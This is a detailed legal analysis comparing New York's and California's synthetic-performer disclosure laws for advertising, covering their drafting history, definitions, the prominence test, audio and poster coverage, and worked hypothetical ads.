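# How California's SB 1050 differs from New York's law on synthetic performers in advertising

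## The two laws and how each came about

New York and California both require advertisers to tell the public when a performer in an advertisement is not a real person. Both statutes use the term "synthetic performer," which broadly means an artificial figure that seems to be a human performer but is not an identifiable real person. Other statutes govern digital copies of known actors. New York's rule is in section 396-b of the state's General Business Law and has applied since June 9, 2026. California's is in section 17610 of the Business and Professions Code, which the legislature created through SB 1050, and applies from January 1, 2027.

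New York's main requirement, set out in the New York State Senate's *Section 396-B Advertisements* (2025), is that a business that produces or creates an advertisement for what it sells must "conspicuously disclose" in the advertisement any synthetic performer it actually knows appears there. California's rule, in the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1050* (2026), forbids anyone to create an advertisement and have it published if it "prominently includes" a synthetic performer but lacks a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" of this. Both states allow advertisers to use any number of synthetic performers as long as they disclose them.

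### Passage and starting dates

Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the New York bill, S.8420, in June 2025, and both houses passed an amended version within eight days. The bill did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until December 1, according to the timeline at Open States (2025), a site that tracks state legislation. She signed it ten days later, and the disclosure rule took effect 180 days after that. The bill's Assembly companion was A.8887-B, so New York sources often cite the law under both numbers.

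Senator Angelique Ashby, a Sacramento Democrat, introduced SB 1050 two months after Hochul signed New York's law. According to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CA SB1050* (2026), every Senate vote was unanimous, and no Assembly committee cast more than two votes against the bill.

| Step | New York (S.8420-A) | California (SB 1050) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | June 9, 2025 | February 12, 2026 |
| Passed the Senate | June 13, 2025 | May 28, 2026 (38–0) |
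| Passed the Assembly | June 17, 2025 | August 31, 2026 (66–7) |
| Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments | – | August 31, 2026 (40–0) |
| Governor signed | December 11, 2025 | September 16, 2026 |
| In force | June 9, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The January date for SB 1050 comes from California's default rule. According to GovBuddy's notes on the bill, most bills signed in one year take effect on January 1 of the next, unless they contain an urgency clause or their own operative date. The final text of SB 1050 has neither. Satellifacts' *Californie / Loi : les publicités produites par IA devront le mentionner* (2026), a French trade report published the day after the signing, also gives January 2027 as the start.

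### How close the California bill was to New York's

SB 1050's opponents described it as an altered copy of New York's law. In August, the technology industry association TechNet sent legislators a *Floor Alert* (2026) that said the bill "is modeled on" the New York law. The drafting history supports this description of the bill in the spring more than in the summer.

Ashby's February text already had New York's exemption for advertisements for films, television programs and games, in nearly the same words. Its definition of a synthetic performer was broader, covering human-like figures made with any "computational techniques". The text could also be read as making broadcasters liable for advertisements that other people had created. The April analysis by the Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), set out amendments that removed many of the differences from New York's law.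 They rewrote the definition to resemble New York's, excluded audio-only advertisements, exempted AI translation of a human performer and relieved media companies of any duty until they received a court order.

In June the bill moved away from New York's law again. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), amendments of June 11 brought audio advertisements back in and made the disclosure requirements less prescriptive. They also replaced "computational techniques" with generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce new text, images, video or audio resembling their training data. The word "prominently" is in the final law but not in the committee's summary of the June version, so it must have been added in August, when the Assembly amended the bill twice more, on the 13th and the 19th.

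### Where each state put its rule

New York amended an existing section of its general business law, 396-b. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) traces the section to chapter 1031 of the laws of 1965. Until June 2026, the section covered advertising by dealers and had nothing to do with performers. A dealer committed a misdemeanor by advertising property in the press or on the air without making it clear that the advertiser was a dealer, or by giving a newspaper or station false details when it asked for a name and business address.

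The 2025 act kept the 1965 rule as subdivision 2 and added the new disclosure rule around it. The new exemptions remove whole classes of advertisement from "this section", not just from the disclosure rule. Read literally, they also exempt a dealer's radio spot from the 1965 rule, which the legislature is unlikely to have intended.

California added Article 10 to the chapter of the Business and Professions Code that contains the False Advertising Law. That law, section 17500 and following, makes it a misdemeanor to advertise with statements that the advertiser knows or should know are untrue or misleading. The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 and following, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets public prosecutors and certain injured private parties sue over them.

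Because of this placement, a violation of section 17610 counts as a violation of section 17500, and plaintiffs may pursue it through the Unfair Competition Law. California's disclosure rule therefore depends on the remedies and requirements of two older statutes, while New York's has its own penalty clause.

### Supporters and stated purposes

SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and broadcasters, backed both laws. It was the New York law's biggest supporter, according to the Associated Press report *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'* (Huamani, 2026). Governor Hochul signed the bill at the union's New York office, according to the city's labor federation (NYC CLC, *Gov. Hochul Signs Union-Backed A.I. Bills at SAG-AFTRA New York Office*). In California, SAG-AFTRA was the bill's official sponsor, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it at the union's headquarters.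 The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that SAG-AFTRA had helped to "craft the language" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026).

SAG-AFTRA's influence on the wording probably predates both bills. The law firm Loeb & Loeb observes that New York's definition closely tracks the one in the union's Commercials Contract, which covers work in advertising. TechNet and its allies opposed SB 1050, but in a June letter to the Assembly committee, *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026), they asked California to align its definition with the 2025 version of the contract, which they called a "negotiated industry standard".

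The committee's example shows why actors cared. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who first appeared in 2025, has featured in several advertisements and videos, and her creator compared her to Scarlett Johansson. California already had law on digital replicas of real performers, but it did not cover a figure with no human original. The Senate Judiciary Committee also cited Lu of Magalu, a Brazilian retailer's virtual influencer, whose posts bring in about $34,000 each, according to the press account it quoted. Other supporters in California included the state labor federation, the Music Artists Coalition and Common Sense Media, a group concerned with children and media.

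Both governors cited consumers and workers as reasons for the laws. On the day New York's rule took effect, Hochul said that disclosure "protects consumers, respects our creative workforce" and keeps the state at the forefront of responsible innovation. Newsom said Californians deserved to know when the person selling to them "isn't a person at all". He also spoke of protecting workers as AI changes the entertainment industry, and the title of his press release mentions workers first.

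California's statute gives only one of these reasons. Its opening findings cover consumers' interest in knowing about synthetic performers and the need to prevent deceptive advertising, but do not mention employment. The omission may be deliberate, since preventing deception is the usual constitutional justification for requiring a label in advertising.

Some of the sponsors' promises go beyond either text. Ashby described SB 1050 as "disallowing AI to replace real people", although the act expressly lets advertisers create and distribute synthetic content. Gianaris, as Hughes reported in *NYS to require advertisers to say if performers are real or AI* (2026), said the New York bill was also meant to protect performers from having AI replace their image and likeness. But the disclosure rule concerns figures that resemble no identifiable performer, so it does not protect any particular actor's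 likeness. The rule may help actors indirectly, if labels embarrass advertisers or put off customers and some advertisers hire people instead. SAG-AFTRA made roughly this argument in Sacramento, saying disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers. Nobody in the debate seems to have offered evidence of how large the effect would be.

### Opponents

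Advertising agencies and advertisers opposed both laws. While the New York bill was pending, the American Association of Advertising Agencies (4As) argued in *New York Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill Draws Industry Opposition Over Broad Scope* that the bill would create "compliance uncertainty" and burden brands that advertise in the state. The Association of National Advertisers also opposed the bill.

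The New York State Broadcasters Association (NYSBA) chose to negotiate and took part in the drafting, though it remained uneasy about how broad the definition was. It reported two results to its members in *Governor Hochul Signs "Synthetic Performers" AI Legislation Into Law With Broadcast Protections* (2025). The law exempts radio and podcast advertisements, and it places the duty for a video advertisement on the creator instead of the station that airs it.

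In California, the 4As, the Association of National Advertisers, the American Advertising Federation and its Orange County chapter opposed SB 1050 outright. TechNet, the Motion Picture Association, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, and the state's chamber of commerce, broadcasters and cable companies opposed it "unless amended". The groups seeking amendments won a change from "computational techniques" to generative AI, which addressed their complaint, made since April, that the bill would catch ordinary editing tools. The final law also exempts AI used solely for accessibility features, as they had asked in the June letter.

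The law contains none of the changes TechNet pressed for hardest. In an August alert, TechNet asked legislators to require a label only where a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material, restore the audio exemption, leave enforcement to the Attorney General alone, and give advertisers 30 days to correct a mistake. After the signing, MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) summarized the industry's remaining objection as one about burdens on "ordinary commercial speech".

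### How law firms summed up the contrast

*AI Actors, Real Penalties*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, compared the two measures while SB 1050 was heading for its Assembly floor vote. It called California's standard of liability "less forgiving" because the bill did not require actual knowledge. It found the bill narrower than New York's law in one respect, since only "prominent" use would require a disclosure.

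On September 2, two days after the legislature's final votes, Jablon and Malouf (2026) of the firm Greenspoon Marder made the same point about prominence in *New York Started It. California Looks To Be Next*. They also noted that California covers AI-generated voices while New York exempts audio-only advertisements, and that California's route to court might prove broader and more familiar to private litigants. They advised against assuming that compliance in one state satisfies the other. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a September post that the firm updated on October 14, contrasted the two laws in a single sentence, on prominent use, voiceovers and enforcement through existing false advertising law.

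All three firms treat prominence as a limit that New York's law lacks. They say less about the form of the disclosure. ArentFox Schiff points out that New York neither prescribes wording nor defines "conspicuous", and Jablon and Malouf quote the sample wording in California's text. Together, these remarks suggest that California's law is narrower in scope but stricter on the form of the disclosure, though none of the three firms says that it is stricter on form.

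### Five test advertisements

Whether the formula holds depends on the advertisement. The five invented advertisements below all promote the same face cream. An agency makes them for the company that sells the cream, which knows which tools the agency used. They run in both states after January 1, 2027, without a label. No artificial face or voice in them resembles an identifiable person.

1. A video on a streaming service. An AI-generated spokeswoman looks into the camera, holds up the jar and recommends the cream.

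2. A podcast spot. An AI-generated voice reads a short script about the cream, and there is no picture at all.

3. A printed poster in a bus shelter. It shows an AI-generated model with the cream on her cheek. Here there is a picture, but no sound or movement.

4. A video with a real actor in front, who does all the talking. Behind the actor an AI-generated crowd cheers for the cream.

5. A video in which a lifelike woman presents the cream much as the spokeswoman does in the first. Animators built and moved her with conventional computer animation and used no generative AI. A viewer could not tell the two videos apart by looking.

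## What counts as a synthetic performer

The animated woman in the fifth advertisement is probably a synthetic performer in New York but not in California. The two definitions share a structure and much of their wording, and her classification depends on a few words that differ. New York's definition is in subdivision 1 of the New York State Senate's *Section 396-B* (2025), and California's is in subdivision (a) of the final text that GovBuddy reproduces.

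| Element | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| The thing itself | "digitally created asset" | "digital figure, voice, or representation" |
| How someone made it | "created, reproduced, or modified by computer" with generative AI "or a software algorithm" | "created in whole or in part" with generative AI |
| Impression | "intended to create the impression" | "creates the realistic impression" |
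| Kind of performance | "audiovisual and/or visual" | "audio, audiovisual, or visual" |
| Who is excluded | an "identifiable natural performer" | an "identifiable natural person" |

Each state's disclosure rule applies only to figures that meet every element of its definition of a synthetic performer. Neither state requires a label for other uses of AI in an advertisement, such as an AI-written slogan or an AI-generated bathroom behind a jar of cream.

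### Generative AI and other software

California took its definition of generative AI almost word for word from a 2024 statute, AB 2013. The definition covers AI systems whose output imitates their training data. New York's definition is similar but adds that the models must be "self-supervised", which means that they learn from raw data without labels supplied by people. This condition hardly matters, because New York's law also covers figures made with software algorithms, including tools that don't meet it. But California's law doesn't cover figures made without generative AI.

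New York does not define "software algorithm", and law firms differ in how confidently they read the phrase broadly. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) says without qualification that any software algorithm is enough, so a digital human made with traditional visual effects software can be a synthetic performer. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* says only that the law may extend that far. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls the status of conventional computer animation, motion capture and digital compositing untested. Neumann's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (2026) finds it unclear whether the legislature intended such a broad reading.

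The text favors Cooley's reading. The words "or a software algorithm" must cover something beyond generative AI, and every animation program runs on algorithms. The same subdivision defines a narrower term, "artificial intelligence", but the drafters did not use it here. The phrase already appears in the first print of the bill, from June 9, 2025, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8420A* (2025). A court could still read the phrase in light of the words beside it and limit it to software that works somewhat like generative AI. Public discussion of the law has mostly been about AI, which might encourage a court to do so.

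The woman in the fifth advertisement meets New York's definition as Cooley reads it. Her animators made her with software and meant her to pass for a human presenter, and she isn't recognizable as any real person. She falls outside California's definition because her animators used no generative AI. The February bill would have included her under the phrase "computational techniques," which the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) quotes.

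Her exclusion fits poorly with the final act's findings, which concern uses that "could reasonably be interpreted as a human performance", because viewers would interpret the first and fifth advertisements in the same way. She would also lose the exclusion if the animators had used an image generator for her skin or hair. She would then be a figure created "in part" with generative AI, and the statute sets no minimum share.

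Animation software with machine-learned components could therefore cause disputes in California. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, made this distinction more explicit when it bargained over its video game contract. Its *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) includes a definition of generative AI that excludes "traditional AI" programmed for specific functions such as character animation. Section 17610 has no equivalent sentence.

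Digital compositing, which combines separately filmed or drawn images in one picture, is much older than generative AI. Suppose an ad agency films twenty real extras and copies them across the frame until they fill a stadium. Software has "reproduced" each extra, and the copies are too small for viewers to recognize anyone, so New York's definition, read literally, might include them. The best counterargument is that the definition begins with a "digitally created asset", and a copied film image of a person is arguably not one. In California, the copies would count only if the agency had used generative AI to make them.

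In motion capture, sensors record a real performer's movements and software transfers them to a digital body. Croke Fairchild points out that the performer may remain recognizable, which would take the figure outside New York's definition. If the face is invented and the movements are ordinary, though, viewers are unlikely to recognize the performer, and the figure would probably meet the definition. In California, the result again depends on whether anyone used generative AI for the face or body.

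Under SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract, a synthetic performer must be wholly synthetic, and a digital character with a live performer's voice does not qualify, according to the union's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024). Neither statute has that exception, so an advertiser cannot avoid either definition simply by hiring an unknown actor to voice an AI-generated face.

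### Intended and actual impressions

New York's definition depends on the impression someone intended the figure to create, while California's depends on the impression it does create. The 2023 agreement that ended the film and television actors' strike used both tests to define one kind of digital replica. That definition, quoted in the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important Safeguards for Actors Around AI Use*, covers an asset that "is intended to create, and does create, the clear impression" of a recognizable performer. Because each statute uses only one of these tests, a figure that doesn't create the impression its makers intended can count as a synthetic performer in one state but not the other.

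Suppose the agency asks a video generator for a lifelike spokeswoman and runs the video even though her skin looks waxy and her lips do not match her words. New York would require a label because the agency meant her to look like a human performer, but she falls outside California's definition because nobody would mistake her for one.

Conversely, the agency might ask for a moving shop mannequin and receive a woman who looks alive. She meets California's definition regardless of what the agency wanted. In New York, according to the law firm Reed Smith, a brief or prompt that asked for a mannequin, cartoon or abstract avatar could support an argument that the advertiser never intended the figure to seem human. But New York's statute does not specify whose intention matters or when. The argument becomes weaker once the agency has seen the result, because an agency that then publishes the video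 may well intend the woman to seem human.

A deliberately stylized avatar falls outside California's definition because the impression it gives is not realistic. If the first advertisement's spokeswoman were an AI-generated drawing with huge eyes and flat colors, she would not count, even if she talked and gestured like a television presenter. Jablon and Malouf make the same distinction, describing the target as a realistic but nonexistent likeness, "not a stylized android".

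California's legislators added the word "realistic" late. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed in June covered a "human-like" figure that "creates the impression" of a human performance. TechNet and its allies were then asking legislators to exempt synthetic performers used for "illustrative or thematic purposes", partly because many advertisements contain clearly stylized or fantastical figures. They did not get the exemption, but the word "realistic" gives them much of what they wanted for such figures.

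New York's definition has no such adjective, so whether the drawn presenter counts there depends on what an "impression" of a human performance means. If it means a belief that a real person performed, she doesn't count, because the agency never tried to create that belief. She may count if the figure only has to come across as a human character. The law firm Croke Fairchild leans toward this broader view, observing that the word "realism" does not appear in the statute. It says that a stylized digital human "intended to read as a person can qualify".

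The narrower view fits the law's purpose better. SAG-AFTRA's (2025) letter asking Governor Hochul to sign the bill described digital likenesses that are "indistinguishable from real humans". The bill's official justification, quoted in *New York State Legislature's Preliminary Response to AI* (Nietes, 2025), was about viewers who have no notice that what they are seeing "is not real". Few people need that notice for a drawing. But a supporter's letter is weak evidence of what legislators meant, and a court that starts from the text could reasonably prefer Croke Fairchild's reading.

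### Voices

In California, a voice alone can be a synthetic performer because the definition includes voices and audio performances. The AI-generated voice in the second advertisement, the podcast spot, therefore qualifies. It does not qualify in New York, where the performance must be at least partly visual. New York also has a separate exemption for audio advertisements, which would exclude the spot anyway.

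It is less clear how New York's law applies to an AI-generated voice in a video, for example when the voice recommends a cream while the picture shows only the jar. California's definition includes such a voice. The Motion Picture Association complained in April that the bill's duties extended to voice-overs, and the final text still covers them.

There are two decent arguments that the voice counts in New York as well. McDermott reads "asset" broadly enough to include synthetic voices. The exemption for audio advertisements also suggests that voices can count, since it would be largely unnecessary if they never could. Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025) reports that a last-minute amendment removed audio-only advertisements from the bill. The amendment suggests that someone thought the rule might otherwise cover them.

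The opposing argument, based on grammar, is that "audiovisual" describes the performance, so a narrator who never appears gives an audio performance whatever the pictures show. Croke Fairchild finds further support in the sponsor's memorandum, which described the definition as covering "audio, audiovisual, and/or visual" performance. The enacted text omits "audio", and the firm takes this as a sign that the legislature chose the narrower scope. It still warns advertisers not to assume that an AI voice-over on a video is excluded.

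The memorandum is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the first print of the bill already lacked the word "audio", so legislators did not remove it between introduction and passage. The memorandum's wording may come from a related proposal. The 4As' *NY Legislature Passes the Nation's First Synthetic Performer Disclosure Bill* describes two other New York bills, A.606-B and S.1228-C, as covering AI-generated "images, voices, or likenesses".

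Based on the statute's text alone, a voice over pictures of a jar probably falls outside New York's definition, but no court has decided the question. If the video showed an AI-generated woman speaking the words, the visible figure would be a synthetic performer regardless of her voice.

### Real people and their digital copies

Neither definition includes a figure recognizable as a particular real person. An AI-generated copy of a famous actress is therefore not a synthetic performer in either state, and other laws, based mainly on consent, govern its use. Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, anyone who knowingly uses another person's voice or likeness in advertising without consent is liable for damages. New York's disclosure law does not change rights under sections 50, 50-f and 51 of the state's Civil Rights Law.

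Section 50-f protects the likenesses of deceased performers, and Hochul signed amendments to it on the same day as the disclosure law. The section previously let defendants defeat some claims over digital replicas by including a conspicuous disclaimer. According to Nietes, the amendments removed that defense, so a disclaimer can no longer substitute for permission.

Under this division, a well-known actress can license an AI copy of herself to sell the cream, and viewers may never learn that it is a copy. She has consented, and neither disclosure law requires the company to reveal that she wasn't filmed for the ad.

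New York's law refers to a "natural performer" and California's to a "natural person", which could matter for a copy of someone who does not perform for a living. The difference has attracted little comment, and Reed Smith paraphrases New York's phrase as "natural person". Suppose customers know the cream company's founder, a chemist, from her picture on the packaging, and the company has an AI copy of her recommend the product. In California she is an identifiable natural person, so the copy is not a synthetic performer. In New York the result depends on whether she is a "performer", which, as Cooley notes, the statute does not define. If the word means someone who performs professionally, her copy is a synthetic performer and needs a label. More likely, "natural performer" simply means a human being as opposed to a synthetic one, in which case the copy is not a synthetic performer in New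 York either.

Recognition also matters when an advertiser alters a real person. If an agency films a model and then uses generative AI to give her a new face that belongs to nobody, Croke Fairchild thinks New York's definition may then cover her, and the words "modified by computer" support this. California's definition would probably cover her too, as a figure created "in part" with generative AI. If the agency had changed her face with conventional software, only New York's definition could apply.

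California's February bill, by contrast, would have left the altered model outside the definition however thoroughly the agency disguised her, because it excluded any figure "based on" or "derived from" an identifiable person. The final text bases the test on whether the person is recognizable instead.

Ordinary retouching, such as smoothing a model's skin, rarely makes her unrecognizable, at least to people who know her. Neither statute specifies who must be able to recognize her. New York's Fashion Workers Act, as quoted in a Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) presentation on digital replicas, excludes "routine photographic edits such as color correction, minor retouching" from its definition of a replica. Section 396-b contains no similar exclusion.

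A figure may also borrow a single feature from a real person. The union's film and television contract requires the actor's consent if a producer uses an actor's name and facial feature in a prompt and the resulting figure has that recognizable feature, such as the actor's eyes. The two disclosure laws have no rule for individual features. A mostly invented face with one actress's eyes would probably be a synthetic performer under both, unless viewers recognized the whole face as hers.

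### Hands and other parts of a body

Several law firms have considered whether an AI-generated hand wearing a watch is a synthetic performer when the picture shows no face or body. Mon (2026) writes in *NY “Synthetic Performer” Law Goes into Effect* that New York's law does not seem to distinguish between part of a performer and a whole one, and that many companies plan to label AI-generated body parts as a precaution. McDermott also thinks the law could cover "isolated human features", because the word "asset" does not require a complete human image. Neumann lists the question among the law's ambiguities. Croke Fairchild calls it unresolved and describes labeling the hand as a choice about risk, since the statute does not clearly require it.

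McDermott and Mon are right that New York's definition does not expressly require a whole body. But the hand must also seem to give a "performance of a human performer", and the word "asset" does not help meet that requirement. Hand modeling is a real job, and a hand that turns to catch the light on a watch is arguably performing. A motionless hand in a catalog is a weaker candidate, though stillness alone does not seem to exclude a figure. Croke Fairchild lists AI-generated models in product photography among the common candidates for coverage, and the woman on the bus-shelter poster is one of these. Because the law defines neither "performer" nor "performance", Croke Fairchild's view that the question is "unresolved" follows most closely from the text.

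The exclusion of identifiable people is little help here, because hardly anyone can recognize a stranger's hand. Even a photograph of a real hand could be covered if it is heavily retouched, since it has been "modified by computer" and viewers could not identify the person. The advertiser would have to argue that the photograph is not a "digitally created asset". That argument is good for light retouching but weaker if software has redrawn most of the hand.

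California's word "representation" is at least as broad as New York's "asset", and a well-made AI hand can easily look realistic. TechNet and its allies seem to have assumed that the June version of SB 1050 covered synthetic hands. Their proposed exemption was meant to include, for example, a synthetic hand "faithfully modeling the advertised product", which they argued posed no realistic risk of deception.

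The legislature declined to add the proposed exemption, but that is only modest evidence that a hand counts as a synthetic performer. The exemption would have covered any synthetic performer used illustratively who neither endorsed the product nor made a material claim about it. That might have included the silent woman on the poster, and legislators may have objected to an exemption that broad. The prominence requirement they added later would not help the watch advertiser much, because a hand wearing the watch in the foreground is illustrating the product.

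## Which advertisements need a disclosure

### Prominence

New York's rule, in the text published by the New York State Senate, applies whenever "a synthetic performer is in such advertisement". It sets no minimum size, screen time or importance for the figure. Croke Fairchild notes that the statute does not distinguish featured performers from background extras, and lists digitally created figures in the background of lifestyle pictures as common candidates for a label. The firm describes labeling extras as the cautious course but does not say the law requires it. Some background figures may fall outside the law because the definition requires a figure to seem to give a human performer's performance. A blurred shape on a distant sidewalk may not do that, but an extra doing something an agency could hire an actor to do probably does.

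California requires a label only if the advertisement "prominently includes" a synthetic performer. In ordinary English the word suggests something large or central, but SB 1050 gives it a definition of its own. In the final text that GovBuddy reproduces, a synthetic performer is prominent if it meets any one of three descriptions:

1. It is in the foreground and demonstrates or illustrates the product or service.
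2. It provides or voices the narration or commercial message, on or off camera.
3. It illustrates or reacts to the narration or commercial message.

The spokeswoman in the first advertisement meets the first two descriptions. In the fourth advertisement, a real actor does all the talking while an AI-generated crowd cheers behind him. The crowd does not meet the first description, because it is in the background, or the second, because it delivers no message. But it is reacting to what the actor says about the cream, and the third description does not mention the foreground. Because the drafters included "in the foreground" in the first description but not the third, a court would probably not read it into the third. The advertisement therefore probably needs a label in California, as it does in New York if extras count there.

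Jablon and Malouf summarize the first two descriptions and leave out the third. An advertiser who relied on their summary would conclude that the cheering crowd needs no label.

The test excludes some figures. If the same generated people walked past the actor without noticing him, they would usually need no label, because they would not react to his message and, in most scripts, would not illustrate it. They might illustrate it if he were saying that the whole town had discovered the cream. A generated passer-by who briefly crosses in front of the camera is in the foreground but demonstrates nothing, so he needs no label either.

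### How the test entered the bill

California legislators heard the example of an artificial cheering crowd before they defined "prominent." In a hearing transcript published by the news organization CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association asks whether a stadium full of people is prominent because it fills much of the screen. She also asks what happens if human actors in the foreground are the main focus. A week later, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Arts, Entertainment, Sports, and Tourism* (2026), Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur asked what disclosure the bill would require if the real Jennifer Lopez appeared in front of the artificial crowd.

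The final definition depends on what the crowd is doing, regardless of its size. In Zbur's example, the fans are cheering a song, so the result depends on whether the song is part of the "commercial message". A jingle about the product would be. An unrelated hit is a harder case, because the advertiser could argue that the fans are cheering the singer, while a prosecutor could argue that her appearance is the message.

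Sources conflict on when the word "prominently" entered the bill. At the June 16 hearing, Robert Boykin of TechNet complained about its "recent removal", and Patack then called the prominence limit a "new amendment". In its analysis, the Assembly privacy committee described the June 11 text without the word. But ArentFox Schiff describes the limit in an article that mentions no committee vote after early July, and LegiScan lists no amendment between June 11 and August 13. If the firm was writing in July, the word was already in the June text and the committee's summary omitted it. The definition was probably added in August, because Zbur and the arts committee's chair, Chris Ward, were still asking for one on June 23.

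### Objections to the definition

In an August floor alert to legislators, TechNet and its allies called the definition of prominence "contrary to an ordinary understanding" of the word and singled out the terms "illustrating" and "reacting". They have a point about "reacting". A generated face in the back row that laughs for a second at the actor's joke about dry skin is reacting to the message, but it is not prominent in any ordinary sense. But the exemption they wanted for illustrative figures went further than restoring the ordinary meaning, since it could have covered a silent figure that fills the screen.

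The third description is also defensible. Advertisers show crowds reacting because other people's approval is persuasive, and a cheering crowd is a kind of endorsement even if nobody in it speaks.

The broader argument for some limit is that if labels are everywhere, consumers will learn to ignore the ones that matter. Boykin made this argument to both committees. It is plausible, but the opponents offered little to support it. In its June letter, TechNet (2026) says that courts have recognized the problem of "label fatigue" but names no case.

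The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, proposed a narrower rule in its testimony, *California's Senate Bill 1050 takes a narrower approach* (2026). It wanted SB 1050 to require a label only when a synthetic performer appears in what looks like a genuine testimonial or professional endorsement. The foundation based this proposal on how advertising law treats human actors. California does not make advertisers disclose that the people in an advertisement are actors, but advertisers add "actor portrayal" or "dramatization" when viewers might otherwise think they are watching a real customer.

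The film studios were willing to accept something similar. Shane Gusman, representing SAG-AFTRA, asked legislators to imagine an acne-cream advertisement in which a synthetic teenager's "before and after images" show a miraculous recovery. Patack replied that her association would probably not oppose a bill limited to advertisements like that.

Supporters wanted more than that. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee and presented the bill there for its author, said she wanted to know whether she was seeing a real human. She told the committee that her 11-year-old son watches commercials and calls out which people are AI. Assemblymember Tina McKinnor accepted that an advertisement's message might not be deceptive but still wanted listeners and viewers to know.

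The two sides disagree about the label's purpose. If it is meant to correct false beliefs about a product, Reason Foundation's test fits better than California's, and the cheering crowd needs no label. New York's lack of a threshold makes more sense if the label is meant to tell people which performers are human. California's definition is a compromise based on how much the figure contributes to the sales pitch, and it doesn't fit either purpose exactly.

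### Audio advertisements

California's law covers "audio advertisements", but New York's exempts them outright, so the AI-generated voice in the second advertisement, the podcast spot, needs a disclosure only in California. The voice is prominent under the second description because it delivers the commercial message. An agency might lose New York's exemption if it uploaded the same podcast to a video site with a still picture of the jar, because the spot would no longer be purely audio. It could still argue that a voice without a visible figure falls outside New York's definition of a synthetic performer.

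California lawmakers twice changed whether SB 1050 would cover audio-only advertisements. The February bill covered "any message" intended to sell something, which was broad enough to include radio. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee set out an amendment excluding audio-only advertisements from the definition of "advertisement". The Senate floor analysis in May described the bill with that exclusion, and the Senate then passed it in that form.

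The exclusion of audio advertisements did not fit well with the bill's definition of a synthetic performer, which still included a "voice". TechNet pointed this out on June 8 and asked legislators to delete the word. Three days later, legislators instead kept it and extended the bill to audio advertisements.

The Assembly privacy committee mentions the audio change together with another aim of the June amendments, to bring SB 1050 closer to SB 1146, a bill about synthetic performers and digital replicas in health advertising. The second aim may partly explain the audio change. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held SB 1146 on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1146* (2026), and the bill went no further, but SB 1050 kept its audio coverage.

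Voice actors argued for covering audio. Tim Friedlander, co-founder of the National Association of Voice Actors, told the arts committee that podcast listeners have no idea whether a voice is human. He said that a national radio network had replaced the voice talent on more than 100 stations with AI-generated voices. The state's broadcasters replied that local radio sells spots of 15 to 30 seconds and cannot show a label while the message plays, because radio has no picture. McKinnor thought the burden was small. She said it takes one second to say "AI generated", and compared the disclosure to the hurried "paid for by" line at the end of a campaign advertisement.

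In August TechNet argued that concern about synthetic performers is "at its weakest" in audio. Friedlander's point suggests the opposite, at least for detection. A viewer can sometimes spot a generated figure by its hands or lips, but a podcast listener has only the voice to judge by. TechNet's argument about cost is stronger, since a spoken label takes up seconds the advertiser has paid for, while a written one can share the screen with the product.

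### Posters and product photographs

New York's law covers still pictures. Its definition includes a "visual" performance as well as an audiovisual one, and its rule applies to an advertisement "in any medium or media". The exemption for media companies names newspapers, magazines, billboards and transit advertisements, and legislators would have had little reason to exempt billboard owners if a billboard advertisement could never break the rule. ArentFox Schiff reads the law as covering outdoor advertising and suggests that advertisers prepare labels for static formats. Croke Fairchild advises companies to check the listings in their online shops. The third advertisement, a bus-shelter poster of an AI-generated model with the cream on her cheek, therefore needs a label in New York if a motionless model counts as performing.

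In California, which material needs a disclosure depends on a badly drafted definition. An "advertisement" is any "audio, video, or audiovisual message, statement, audiovisual recording, digital communication, or other representation" that is meant to sell goods or services. It is unclear whether "audio, video, or audiovisual" describes everything in the list or only "message". A printed poster is certainly a representation, but it is not audio, video or audiovisual, so it is covered only if those words describe "message" alone.

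If the format words before "message" describe the whole list, the law does not cover the poster. The drafting history supports this reading. The February text had no format words before "message". The April amendments inserted "audiovisual", the text that the Senate passed had "video or audiovisual", and the June amendments added "audio". These changes would have achieved little if "other representation" already included every format.

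The company that sells the cream can also rely on the definition of an advertising medium. Section 17610 forbids a person to create an unlabeled advertisement and cause its publication "in an advertising medium". The term covers broadcasters, online platforms, publishers, others listed in the definition, and any other entity that carries "an audio or audiovisual advertisement". A firm that rents out bus shelters for printed posters carries neither kind. Finally, a violation is also a crime under the False Advertising Law, and courts often resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

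The act can also be read to cover posters. Its list includes an "audiovisual recording", and it makes no sense to speak of an audio or audiovisual "audiovisual recording". So the opening words may describe only the message, or the message and the statement, leaving "other representation disseminated in any manner or by any means" to cover posters. The April amendments support this reading because they added a separate sentence to exclude audio-only advertisements, which was unnecessary if "audiovisual" already applied to the whole list. The definition of a synthetic performer also lists "visual" performances separately from audiovisual ones, although "visual" could mean silent video as well as photographs. And the act names publishers as advertising media without saying that they must publish sound or video.

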